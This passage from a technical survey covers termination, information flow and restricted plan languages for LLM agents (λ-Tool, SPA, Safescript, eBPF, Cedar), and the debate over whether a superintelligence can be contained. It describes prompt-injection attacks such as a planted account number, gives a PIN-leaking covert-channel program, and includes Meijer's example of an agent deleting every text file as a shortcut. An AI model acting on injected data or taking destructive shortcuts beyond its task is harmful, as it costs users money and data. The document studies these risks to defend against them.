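This explains why fuel works on any program. A runtime can enforce a safety property by intervening just before a violation, as long as it can recognize the forbidden step. It can't enforce termination this way, because a program might still halt no matter how long it has run. Someone has to prove termination in advance or replace it with a limit. For example, a cap of five attempts on task B, the payment program, guarantees that the program never charges the card a sixth time, but gives up the guarantee that the payment eventually goes through.

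Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose task A must halt after emailing every customer exactly once. This combines the safety property that *if* the program halts, it has emailed every customer exactly once, with the liveness property that it halts. A program that never halts satisfies the safety property trivially. To prove the safety property, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, while to prove termination, one looks for a quantity that falls as the program runs but can't fall forever, such as the pair $(k, n)$ in Turing's proof.

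### Type soundness in languages that loop

The most common guarantee that a type system gives is a safety property. Type soundness means that a well-typed program never gets stuck on a step that makes no sense, such as applying $\text{send}$ to a customer instead of an email. The usual proof has two parts:

- **Preservation:** reduction keeps a term's type, which is the subject reduction result from the simply typed calculus.
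- **Progress:** a closed, well-typed term is either a finished value or can take another step.

A well-typed program is finished or can take a step, and it is still well typed after that step. By induction, it is well typed after $n$ steps, for every $n$. This argument does not require the run to end.

Adding the constant $\text{fix}$, which restores general recursion, breaks neither preservation nor progress. If $M$ has type $\tau \to \tau$, then $\text{fix}\;M$ and its reduct $M\,(\text{fix}\;M)$ both have type $\tau$, so preservation holds. Progress holds because $\text{fix}\;M$ can always take a step. The term $\text{fix}\,(\lambda x.\,x)$ runs forever and is well typed at every step. In such a language, task B could retry a million times, and each retry would call $\text{pay}$ with an invoice.

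Types can also record a program's effects, and the same kind of proof then shows that no finite part of a run has a forbidden effect. Zhou and colleagues' language-based agent control can therefore allow unrestricted recursion. Soundness still requires each tool to return a value of its declared type. The checker checks only the program, so the runtime has to check the tools' results as they arrive.

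### Proofs as programs

Termination becomes essential when a type serves as a proof. The typing rules of the simply typed calculus are also rules of logic if one reads $\sigma \to \tau$ as "$\sigma$ implies $\tau$". The application rule then says that $\tau$ follows from $\sigma \to \tau$ and $\sigma$. The abstraction rule says that deriving $\tau$ from the assumption $\sigma$ proves $\sigma \to \tau$. Under this reading, known as the Curry–Howard correspondence, a closed term is a proof of the proposition that its type expresses. For example,

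$$\lambda f.\lambda g.\lambda a.\; g\,(f\,a) \;:\; (A \to B) \to (B \to C) \to (A \to C)$$

proves that if $A$ implies $B$ and $B$ implies $C$, then $A$ implies $C$.

A logic is useful only if some propositions have no proof. In the simply typed calculus without constants, no closed term has a base type $b$, and the reason is termination:

1. Suppose that some closed term had type $b$. It would reduce to a normal form, which would also have type $b$ and be closed.
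2. A normal form is either an abstraction or a variable applied to zero or more arguments.
3. An abstraction has an arrow type, not $b$. In the other case the variable would be free, but the term is closed. So no such term exists.

The first step fails in a language that loops, which is how $\text{fix}\,(\lambda x.\,x)$ comes to prove every proposition.

For an agent, the consequences depend on what the runtime does with proofs. With dependent types, a developer could make the email tool demand evidence that the customer owes money:

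$$\text{send} : (c : \text{Customer}) \to \text{Overdue}\;c \to \text{Receipt}$$

A program is meant to get a value of type $\text{Overdue}\;c$ only from a tool that has checked the accounts. If the language has general recursion, the agent can supply $\text{fix}\,(\lambda p.\,p)$ instead, and the checker accepts it. An interpreter that evaluates arguments before calling a function will loop on this false proof and never reach $\text{send}$, so no wrong email goes out. But compilers for such languages often delete proofs before the program runs, because proofs don't affect the result. The email then goes to a customer who owes nothing. The same happens with an interpreter that evaluates an argument only when a function uses it, because $\text{send}$ never uses the proof.

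A runtime that accepts proofs without evaluating them needs every proof to terminate, but a designer can let other code loop forever.

### Leaks through halting

Termination also matters for keeping secrets. Noninterference requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs, so that two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to an outside observer. Because it compares runs, it is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and the rule that every finite part of a run can be checked by itself does not apply.

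Most tools that check noninterference ignore runs that never finish. In 2008, Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed how much this lets through. Here is their main example in Python, with a four-digit PIN as the secret:

```python
for i in range(10_000):
    post(i)              # anyone can see this
    if i == pin:
        while True:
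            pass
```

The last number posted is the PIN. A standard checker still accepts the program because the outer loop, which posts the numbers, doesn't depend on the secret, and the inner branch, which does, posts nothing and changes no public variable. Jif for Java, FlowCaml for a relative of OCaml, and the SPARK Examiner for Ada all accepted programs of this form.

Researchers had often defended such checkers by saying that a program can reveal only one bit per run, by halting or failing to halt. Askarov and colleagues point out that this is true only if the program delivers all its output at the end. A program that produces output as it runs can reveal the whole secret, but only slowly. At each point, the observer sees either the next output, whose value doesn't depend on the secret, or silence. With at most $t$ outputs, the observer can therefore see at most $t+1$ different sequences,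 so distinguishing all $N$-bit secrets takes at least $2^N - 1$ outputs.

This protects long secrets but not short ones. On a 3 GHz machine, their test program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. They estimate that leaking a credit card number would take about 18 and a half days, and they consider leaking a 128-bit encryption key infeasible. An agent's program that handles PINs or one-time codes is vulnerable because these secrets are short. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and information flow, cites their result.

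In a total language without crashes, every run finishes, so a checker that covers all finished runs covers every run. The PIN program can't be written in such a language as it stands, but the agent can replace the inner loop with `for _ in range(10**30): pass`, which halts only after trillions of years. An observer learns the PIN just as quickly. A crash works as well as a loop, as Askarov and colleagues show with a stack overflow. Running out of fuel works too.

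A proof of termination therefore closes this leak in the formal model but not in practice, unless the time between outputs is also independent of the secret. A more effective defense is for the runtime to hold the outputs and release either all or none of them at a fixed deadline. The observer then learns only whether the program finished in time, which is one bit per run in any language.

### Does termination make behavior decidable?

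A more ambitious claim is that terminating languages make a program's behavior predictable. The argument is that the halting problem prevents any checker from predicting what arbitrary programs do, and that this obstacle disappears if every program halts.

The general form of the obstacle is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. As Hoyrup (2015) states it in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, no procedure can decide any nontrivial property of the function that a program computes, where a nontrivial property is one that some programs have and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a checker can still decide whether a program is shorter than 100 lines.

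Rice's theorem applies to languages such as Python, which can express every computable function, including functions that are undefined on some inputs. It doesn't apply to total languages, where some questions become decidable. For example, no checker can tell for every Python program whether it returns 7 on input 0, but in a total language a checker can run the program on 0 and look at the result. Any question about a program's outputs on finitely many inputs can be answered this way, although running the program may take too long to be practical.

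Questions about all inputs are another matter. Consider the primitive recursive functions, which bounded loops over numbers can compute. Whether such a function ever outputs 0 is undecidable, one of several problems about these functions that Matos (2016) studies in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*. For any Turing machine $M$, started on an empty tape, let

$$
h_M(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M \text{ has halted by step } n\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
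$$

The proof then takes three steps:

1. $h_M$ is primitive recursive, because a program can compute it with a loop of $n$ passes that simulates one step of $M$ per pass.
2. $h_M$ outputs 0 for some $n$ exactly when $M$ halts.
3. A procedure that could decide whether $h_M$ ever outputs 0 would therefore decide whether $M$ halts. No procedure can do that for every $M$.

Every call to $h_M$ halts in modest time. Suppose the program deletes a file whenever it would have returned 0. No checker can decide, for every program of this kind, whether some input makes it delete the file. Trying the inputs $0, 1, 2, \ldots$ in turn will find such an input if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

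Hoyrup describes exactly which properties are decidable for the primitive recursive functions and for any other class of total functions whose programs a computer can list. These properties are built from two kinds of test. The first checks whether the function takes given values on finitely many inputs. The second uses a fixed computable function $g$ that grows without bound, and checks whether, for every $n$, one of the first $g(n)$ programs in the list reproduces the function's first $n$ values. Only finitely many $n$ need checking, because once $g(n)$ reaches the position of the program under test, that program itself meets the condition.

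Some languages are weak enough that questions about all inputs are decidable. In the pure simply typed calculus, the yes/no tests on strings at a fixed input type correspond to finite automata, so one can decide whether a test accepts any string by checking for a path from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state. But most agent scripts need numbers and bounded loops, and a language with both can compute $h_M$.

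A checker for such a language can still be useful if it is allowed to reject some safe programs. For example, it can reject every program that contains a call to the delete function, even if the program would never reach the call.

### The dispute over containing a superintelligence

Two papers apply these results to AI as a whole and reach opposite conclusions. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021) argues that nobody can build a reliable control program for a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The control program would have to stop the AI's program $R$ from acting on an input $D$ if this would harm people, and allow it otherwise.

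The proof constructs a program called HaltHarm. It takes a Turing machine $T$ and an input $I$, runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation so that $T$ can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an operation that harms people. HaltHarm is harmful exactly when $T$ halts on $I$. A procedure that always decided correctly whether a program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem.

The argument holds only if the control program must handle arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and takes the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that engineers verify programs written in restricted languages, such as train-scheduling programs, but they think a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent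 solution* likewise argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable behavior.

They also need the control program to be exact, and this premise is easier to give up. A cautious control program could refuse every program that contains the harmful operation. It could also let HaltHarm run and block the operation when the program reaches it, because "never performs this operation" is a safety property. Neither method has to solve the halting problem. Real harm doesn't come as one labeled operation, and an AI might cause it through a series of emails that are each harmless. Recognizing such a series is hard because it is hard to say what counts as harm, and the undecidability proof assumes that this is already defined.

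*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always halt, on the grounds that nobody can verify arbitrary ones. Its basic example is a neural network, which computes its output with a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication. Suppose the input always has $L$ bits and a judge function returns "true" or "false" for any pair of an input and an output. A checker can then run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge function to each pair, so whether the network always behaves acceptably is decidable.

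Melo and colleagues also say that ensuring that a system halts makes its other properties decidable. This is false for halting systems in general, and $h_M$ is a counterexample. The properties of their networks are decidable because the networks halt *and* take inputs of a fixed length. An agent's program meets the second condition only if the runtime caps the length of every tool's answer and the number of calls. Even then, decidability has little practical value, because a single answer of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, can take more than $10^{240}$ forms. Melo and colleagues concede that checking every input is intractable and that a system with decidable properties may still be misaligned.

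Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter, which needs fewer resources. The runtime passes each output to the judge and, if the judge rejects it, substitutes a harmless output that the judge accepts. They present the filter as a method for models that are guaranteed to halt, but the safety part of its guarantee doesn't depend on halting. If the runtime releases nothing until the judge has approved it, a model that never finishes releases nothing, so termination is needed only for getting an answer.

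They also note that putting a halting model inside an agent's loop can produce a system that never halts, whose outputs were judged only one at a time. Their remedies include a counter over the whole run, which turns "the agent stops" into a safety property. Another is to give the system a utility function

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

in which $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and the cost $C(t)$ of running for a time $t$ eventually exceeds any reward. This is weaker than a counter. It favors stopping only if the system really does maximize $U$, whereas the runtime's counter works whatever the model outputs.

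The two papers can both be right because they describe different systems. Alfonseca and colleagues assume arbitrary programs and require an exact verdict, while Melo and colleagues assume programs that halt on inputs of bounded size. Agent scripts in a restricted language with bounded inputs fit the second description, so the remaining obstacle is the number of cases.

### The specification gap

Both papers start by assuming that someone has already defined harm or acceptable output. In practice this is often where a guarantee fails, because a proof covers only the property that somebody stated. The body of task A has type $\text{Customer} \to \text{Receipt}$, and so does

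$$\lambda c.\,(\lambda r.\,\text{send}\,(\text{reminder}\;c))\,(\text{send}\,(\text{reminder}\;c))$$

This function sends the reminder, discards the receipt and sends the reminder again. It is well typed and halts, so only a specification that limits the number of emails would rule it out.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives a fuller example. The paper presents Agentic Redux, an architecture for several agents that work on shared data. No agent can change the data directly. Each one sees only the part it needs and sends proposals to a central component, the meta-agent, which handles them one at a time:

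1. It computes the state that the proposed change would produce.
2. It checks this state against a list of invariants.
3. If all of them hold, it makes the change. Otherwise it rejects the proposal or refers it to a person.
4. It adds an entry with the decision to a permanent log.

Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it, so the agents could overspend if they acted independently. The meta-agent approves the first proposal it receives and rejects the second.

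Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every state the system can reach, whatever the language models answer. The proof is an induction over steps, like the proof of type soundness. Only approved proposals change the data, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only after the resulting state passes every check. The theorem therefore covers runs that never end. If an agent or an invariant check never returns, the system hangs with its data intact. A language model wrote about 90% of the formal appendix, which is inconsistent about these hanging states. It contains a remark that type safety excludes them, but the type safety theorem allows them. The proof about invariants doesn't rely on that remark.

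A human expert writes an ontology, which is a structured description of the objects, processes and rules in a field. A language model then derives the agents' roles and the invariants from the ontology. Sterling explicitly excludes badly specified invariants from the guarantee.

In one of the paper's two applications, Arizona's public health insurance covers three detailed drug tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days, but only one in seven days for a patient in the first month. A patient in the higher tier has a detailed test on March 23. On March 26 a quick test finds opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. The insurance won't pay for it, because the positive result has moved the patient to the lower tier. If the expert had left the rule about changing tiers out of the ontology, the theorem would still be true, but the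 meta-agent would have approved the claim and the log would have recorded that every invariant held.

In the other application, the disclosure of security flaws, an organization publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a report it is keeping secret, so that it can later prove when it had the report. The invariants ensure that each later release matches a published fingerprint and that nobody releases the same report twice. They don't ensure that the organization ever releases the report, so a system that never released anything would satisfy all of them. Eventual release is a liveness property, which Sterling defers to a later paper.

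To find missing invariants, Sterling advises following the central object, such as a patient or a security flaw, through its life cycle and asking at each transition whether the listed invariants exclude everything they should. The domain expert has to judge this, and no type checker can confirm that the list is complete.

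## Plan and script languages without unbounded loops

Programmers outside AI have long used languages without unbounded loops, usually where one party has to run code that another party wrote. The Linux kernel, the build system Bazel and the authorization language Cedar all restrict programs this way. They differ in what they guarantee and what they give up for it, and users of two of them later got some loops back.

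### eBPF and the Linux kernel

Linux runs eBPF programs inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, where they filter network packets or record what other programs do. A program that never ended there could freeze the machine, so the kernel checks each program with a verifier before loading it. At first the verifier rejected every program with a loop. Corbet wrote in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (2018) that this ruled out many useful programs.

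Users worked around the ban by telling the compiler to unroll each loop, copying its body once for every pass. Fastabend (2018), a developer on the networking project Cilium, described programmers rewriting unnatural code until the compiler happened to produce a version the verifier would accept. The kernel patch *bpf* (Starovoitov, 2019) then made the verifier simulate every pass of a loop itself. Bounded loops arrived in Linux 5.3, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

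The verifier proves that a program halts by following every path to its end. It stops after examining a million instructions across all paths, and rejects the program if any path is unfinished. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) measured this limit with a loop of three instructions. The verifier examined $3K + 13$ instructions for $K$ passes, so 350,000 passes would have required 1,050,013, and it rejected the program. The program could never reach the loop, but the verifier hadn't detected that. Branches inside a loop can use up the limit faster, because each one can double the number of paths.

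For longer loops, the kernel developers added functions that do the looping themselves. One of them, bpf_loop, allows about 8 million passes. *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* explains that the verifier checks the loop body only once because the function guarantees that the loop ends. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes similar iterators, which the verifier assumes will eventually run out of items. These functions work like the constant *each* in the typed version of task A, the program that emails every customer with an overdue invoice, because the designer writes the loop and the checker assumes that it ends.

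The limits still shape how people write eBPF programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to satisfy the verifier. In 27, the developers split up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits, and in 9 they worked around bugs in the verifier. BMC's developers had to divide their in-kernel cache into seven programs that call one another.

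The verifier also rejects safe programs when it can't prove they are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up $u$ bytes and the second at most $800 - u$, so the program never writes past the end. But the verifier tracks the two sizes separately, each as a number between 0 and 800. It therefore calculates that their sum could reach 1,600 and rejects the program.

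Researchers have proposed letting the user attach a proof in such cases and having a small checker in the kernel verify it. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker of one such extension. The checker left some proof steps unchecked, and a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs and that its running time grows at most linearly with the size of its input. It is also 1.3 times as fast as the original.

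Attackers have repeatedly exploited bugs in the standard eBPF system too. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, eBPF's developers responded by turning it off by default for unprivileged users, so it now mainly serves people whom the machine's owner already trusts. Code written by an agent doesn't deserve the same trust if a web page or an email can influence it.

### Starlark and Cedar

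Starlark is a dialect of Python that Google designed for the configuration files of Bazel. It has no `while` loops, its `for` loops run only over finite sequences, and changing a list while looping over it is an error. It also forbids recursion. Because it has no static types to detect self-application before a program runs, the interpreter raises an error when a program calls a function while an earlier call to the same definition is still active.

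This rule stops $\Omega$, the smallest looping term. In `(lambda x: x(x))(lambda x: x(x))`, the first function calls the second, the second calls itself, and the interpreter reports an error. The rule also stops Landin's knot, where a function calls itself through a memory cell. Since each definition can have at most one active call, calls can't nest more deeply than the number of definitions in the program. Because loops are also finite, every program halts.

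However, the error appears only at run time. That does little harm in a build file, which only computes a description of what to build, but an agent's script could fail after sending half its emails. The ban also excludes harmless recursion, such as a function that walks through nested folders. The Go implementation of Starlark has an option that allows recursion and `while` loops.

Amazon's Cedar gives up much more. It is a language for access policies, each of which permits or forbids an action on a resource under stated conditions. Policies have no loops and can't define functions. This makes it possible to answer questions about all requests at once, which is undecidable for languages with numbers and bounded loops. To check that a new policy permits nothing the old one refused, a tool translates both into logical formulas and looks for a request $r$ with

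$$\text{new}(r) \wedge \neg\,\text{old}(r)$$

The search uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values, such as numbers or text, that make a formula true. If no such request exists, the change is safe in this respect.

Google applies the same technique to CEL, an expression language that can test every item in a list but has no unbounded loops. In an example from Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), a policy is supposed to block unapproved privileged requests to production systems. The solver finds a counterexample in which a request from a user who belongs to no groups gets through. Google presents the tool as a way to check changes to policies that an AI has written.

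Starlark's restrictions guarantee that a program halts, while Cedar's also let a solver determine what a policy will do. Agents process lists and text, so a language for them has to be closer to Starlark in what it can express. Its checker can therefore usually answer only narrower questions than Cedar's can.

### Finding a plan and running one

AI researchers studied plans without loops long before language models could write them. In the classical formalism, STRIPS, a state is a set of facts that are true or false. Each action specifies which facts must hold before it runs (its preconditions), which facts it makes true, and which facts it makes false. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal.

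Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the facts are plain propositions. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One reason is that even the shortest plan can be very long. For example, 30 facts can represent the digits of a binary number, with one action for each digit. The action changes that digit from 0 to 1 and resets all lower digits to 0, but it is allowed only when the lower digits are all 1. Each action therefore adds 1 to the number, so getting from all zeros to all ones takes $2^{30} - 1$ actions, more than a billion.

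A planner can still solve such problems in limited memory, because it doesn't have to store the whole plan. To check whether $2^k$ actions can lead from state $s$ to state $t$, it tries every possible halfway state $m$ and checks in the same way whether $2^{k-1}$ actions can lead from $s$ to $m$ and another $2^{k-1}$ from $m$ to $t$. The second check can reuse the memory from the first. The search takes a very long time but stores only one halfway state for each value of $k$.

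Hierarchical planning starts from tasks instead of a goal. The planner uses given recipes to replace each task with smaller ones until only actions remain. For example, "arrange a trip" might become "book a flight" and "book a hotel". Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that if a recipe may contain the task it replaces, and the parts of different tasks may interleave, no procedure can always decide whether a plan exists.

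The proof encodes an undecidable problem, whether two context-free grammars (sets of rules for building strings) can produce the same string. Each grammar becomes a task, each grammar rule a recipe, and each letter an action. Preconditions make the two tasks' actions alternate, so each letter from the first grammar must be followed by the same letter from the second. A plan then exists exactly when the grammars have a string in common. Whether a plan exists becomes decidable if tasks can't recur, or if every recipe puts its parts in a strict order.

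Both results concern the search for a plan. Any plan the search finds is a finite list of actions, so running it ends if each action does. A STRIPS plan is also easy to check by applying its actions in order from the initial state and testing whether each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and whether the goal holds at the end. In hierarchical planning, the recipes can be recursive and the search may never end, but any plan it finds still has no loops.

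In an agent, a language model searches for a plan, and the runtime only has to check and run it. The model writes one plan of limited length and may get it wrong, so the hardness of planning leads to failed plans rather than a runtime that hangs. Anthropic (2026) has hosted a talk about a research assistant that divides the work this way, with one component writing a plan in a custom language that is not Turing-complete and another interpreting it.

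### λ-Tool

The language closest to the simply typed lambda calculus is λ-Tool, which Shah (2026), in *λ-Tool*, designed for language models to write instead of Python. It has functions, records, lists, conditionals and calls to tools, but no recursion and no `while`. All repetition goes through four operations on finite lists:

- *map* applies a function to every item;
- *filter* keeps the items that pass a test;
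- *fold* combines the items into one value;
- *traverse* applies a function that calls tools, and stops at the first error.

Every tool call returns either `Ok` with a result or `Err` with an error. The program must handle both cases, or the checker rejects it. In Shah's syntax, task A looks roughly like this:

```text
tool overdue: Unit -{Read}-> {customers: List {email: String}};
tool send_email: {to: String, body: String} -{Write}-> {sent: Bool};

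let remind = fn c: {email: String} =>
  exec tool send_email {to = c.email, body = "Your invoice is overdue."} in
match exec tool overdue () {
  Ok(found) => match traverse remind found.customers {
    Ok(receipts) => "all sent",
    Err(e) => "stopped at a failed email"
  },
  Err(e) => "could not read the list"
}
```

The first two lines declare the tools, with each tool's effect inside its arrow. Before the program runs, the checker uses row types, which list each record's fields, to confirm that a customer has an `email` field. It uses the effect annotations to confirm that *traverse* is the right operation, since *map*, *filter* and *fold* accept only functions without effects. It also analyzes results to confirm that both tool calls have an error branch.

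The checker relies on the declarations being correct. If a developer declares a tool as `Read` but it also deletes records, the program still passes. The checker also doesn't examine how the program behaves after an error. If the tenth customer has a bad address, *traverse* stops and the customers after that one get no reminder.

Task B, which retries a payment until it succeeds, needs a limit. One might try to get three attempts by running *traverse* over a list of three items, but this does the opposite of what the user wants. Because *traverse* continues after a success and stops after an error, it would charge a working card three times and give up on a failing one at once. *Fold* could remember an earlier success, but its function may not call tools. So the model has to write out each attempt:

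```text
match exec tool pay "invoice 17" {
  Ok(r) => "paid",
  Err(e) => match exec tool pay "invoice 17" {
    Ok(r) => "paid at the second attempt",
    Err(e) => "failed twice"
  }
}
```

Task C, which follows links until a given page turns up, changes more. A search one link deep fetches the starting page and passes its links to *traverse*. To search two links deep, the model nests a second *traverse* inside the first, and so on, so the length of the program fixes the depth of the search. The function inside *traverse* can't pass information from one call to the next, so the program can't record visited pages or stop once it finds the target. On a site with 50 links per page, a search three links deep makes 127,551 fetches, many of them to the same pages. One dead link ends the search, unless the tool reports dead links as ordinary empty pages.

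For both tasks, it is probably better to give the agent another tool, such as one that searches up to a given number of pages on a site. The loop is then in code that a developer wrote, as it is with the kernel's bpf_loop.

As in other terminating languages, a λ-Tool program can still require too much computation, so Shah's interpreter also has an optional fuel limit.

The repository contains 178 tests of the checker and interpreter. Twenty of them test general properties on 200,000 randomly generated well-typed programs, and a further 20 programs were written by hand to try to get around the type system. These tests are evidence that the implementation does what Shah intended, but they don't show whether language models can write λ-Tool well. The models' training data contains almost no λ-Tool code. Quasar, another language for agents, avoids this problem by letting the model write a subset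 of Python.

#### Linear types for one-time actions

λ-Tool also has linear types, which mark values that a program must use exactly once. Shah includes them to prevent a program from accidentally repeating a write. In the simply typed calculus, both halves of an application $M\,N$ may use every variable in the context. The linear rule divides the variables between them:

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash M : \sigma \multimap \tau \qquad \Delta \vdash N : \sigma}{\Gamma,\, \Delta \vdash M\,N : \tau}$$

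Here $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ have no variable in common, so no variable can end up in two places. The variable rule changes too. It now applies only when the context contains that one variable and nothing else, which prevents the program from leaving any variable unused. (λ-Tool writes a linear type as `!T`. In Girard's linear logic the same mark has the opposite meaning, that the program may copy a value.)

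To use this for payments, a runtime could issue a permit for each charge that the user has approved, and the payment tool could require one:

$$\text{pay} : \text{Permit} \multimap \text{Receipt}$$

The checker rejects a program that calls *pay* twice, because the program would need the permit twice. If the program branches, both branches must use the permit. λ-Tool also forbids a function from using a permit created outside it, because *map* or *traverse* might call that function many times.

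The "exactly once" rule can be too strict. If the invoice turns out to be wrong, the program can't leave the permit unused. The designer must either add a tool that cancels permits or relax the rule to "at most once", as the language LFPL does for its diamonds.

Retrying a payment also seems impossible at first, since the first attempt uses up the permit. But the tool can return the permit when an attempt fails:

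$$\text{pay} : \text{Permit} \multimap \text{Receipt or Permit}$$

If the tool returns the permit only when the bank confirms that it took no money, no well-typed program can charge the customer twice on one permit, no matter how many attempts it makes. If the connection drops, the charge may have gone through, so the tool must keep the permit and report that the outcome is unknown. With these types, one can rule out double charges by checking this tool instead of every program the agent might write.

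This guarantee covers a single program. If the agent writes a second program for the same invoice and the runtime issues a second permit, the customer still pays twice. To prevent this, the runtime has to keep a record of which approvals it has already used.

### SPA

An agent that reads emails or web pages is exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text and the model follows them. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) counters this by having the model write the whole plan before any tool runs. The model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but never the tools' outputs. An ordinary interpreter then carries out the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps.

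Plans are lists of steps in JSON. A step can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, display something to the user, branch on a comparison or loop over a collection. The sixth kind of step passes untrusted text to a separate language model, which has no access to tools and must return data in a given format. Arguments can only be fixed values, variables or parts of variables, so a plan can't add two numbers.

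Girrens and Wang made the language this small so that a checker could trace where data flows, but termination follows as well. A plan can't call itself, and no step can lengthen a collection while a loop goes through it. If a plan has $s$ steps, its loops nest at most $d$ deep and no collection has more than $n \ge 1$ items, the interpreter carries out at most

$$s \cdot n^d$$

steps. A runtime could compute this bound in advance if every tool had a cap on the length of its answers.

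The checker gives every value a label with two parts, one for how secret it is and one for how trustworthy. A value computed from several others is as secret as the most secret of them and as trustworthy as the least trustworthy. Write $C(x)$ and $I(x)$ for the secrecy and trustworthiness of the data $x$ that goes into a tool call, and $\sqsubseteq$ for "is at most". The checker accepts a call to tool $f$ if

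$$C(x) \sqsubseteq C_{\text{in}}(f) \quad\text{and}\quad I_{\text{in}}(f) \sqsubseteq I(x)$$

where $C_{\text{in}}(f)$ is the most secret data that $f$ may receive and $I_{\text{in}}(f)$ the least trustworthy data it will accept. The data $x$ includes the conditions and collections that decide whether the call happens at all.

Suppose an agent stores an invoice on Monday in which an attacker has planted a false account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent plans to retrieve it and pay the account listed, just as the user wanted. A defense that looks only for hidden instructions would find nothing wrong. But the account number still has the low trust label it received on Monday, and the payment tool requires a higher one, so the checker rejects the plan before any tool runs.

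The same rule can block task A. If the developer labeled the source of the customer list as untrusted, everything inside the loop is untrusted too, and the email tool may block the emails even though every address is correct.

Girrens and Wang tested the flow check with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. Without attacks, the agent completed 53.0% of the tasks with the check off and 29.0% with it on. The checker rejected about half of all plans, typically because they passed a tool's output to a more sensitive tool. In 949 runs with planted instructions, four attacks succeeded without the flow check and none with it.

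Writing the plan first therefore stopped nearly every attack in this benchmark, and adding the flow check stopped the last four, with a loss of 24 percentage points. This result probably understates the flow check's value, because AgentDojo's attacks mostly plant instructions, which can't affect a planner that never reads them, whereas the flow check is meant for planted values such as the account number. Girrens and Wang also tested tasks spread over several requests, but they acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed threats.

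All this depends on the developer's labels. A wrong label can make the checker reject safe plans or accept dangerous ones. The runtime must also trust the user's request, because SPA doesn't defend against an attacker who writes it directly.

### Safescript

Safescript resembles JavaScript but has no loops or recursion. According to its documentation, *safescript*, the parser builds a graph of which functions call which and rejects any program whose graph contains a cycle. Programs can repeat work only through map, filter and reduce over finite arrays.

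Its programs are also easy to analyze because they must name each stored secret they read and each server they contact as fixed text, not as a variable. A checker can therefore list every secret and server from the source alone, along with which data might flow where. This list is called the program's signature. For a program that looks up a user, it might show that an API key goes only to `api.example.com`. A program that imports code from elsewhere states the signature that code should have. If an update to the imported code starts sending the key to a second server, the signature changes and the build fails.

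This analysis is conservative, although the documentation calls it exact. For an `if`, the checker counts the data flows of both branches, even though only one runs. The signature may therefore list a server that the program never contacts, but it doesn't omit one that it does.

The claim that users no longer need timeouts is harder to defend, because reduce can double the length of a text for each item in an array. Safescript also computes limits on memory and running time by adding up the amounts declared for each operation in the program. If it counts an operation inside map only once, the limits are far too low for a long array.

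The termination argument may have a gap where programs import one another. According to the documentation, circular imports are impossible because every import must include a hash (a fingerprint of the imported file), and two files can't each contain the other's fingerprint. But an example on the same page marks the hash as optional. Without hashes, two files could import each other, so the resolver would need its own check for cycles.

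Task A can be written in the language, but map runs its calls in parallel, so if one email fails, the others may already have been sent.

According to the documentation, the language can't sort a list. The limit comes from its small set of array operations, which a developer could extend, and not from the ban on recursion, since bounded loops are enough for sorting. Any operation the developer adds becomes part of the trusted part of the system, along with the interpreter, which runs programs inside the developer's application without a sandbox. The documentation reports no tests with language models.

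### Meijer's verified plans

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the programming language designer Erik Meijer goes further than checking types and data flows. He proposes that an agent write its plan before it reads any data, and that a solver then check the plan against a specification of what the user wants. In one of his examples, an agent must delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. Its deletion tool accepts patterns, and the model takes a shortcut by using `*.txt`, which deletes every text file.

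Let $F$ be the set of files before the plan runs and $F'$ the set afterwards. An obvious specification for the task is

$$\text{foo.txt} \notin F' \;\wedge\; \text{bar.txt} \notin F'$$

The shortcut satisfies it. What is missing is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same:

$$\text{for every file } f \text{ other than foo.txt and bar.txt:}\quad f \in F' \Leftrightarrow f \in F$$

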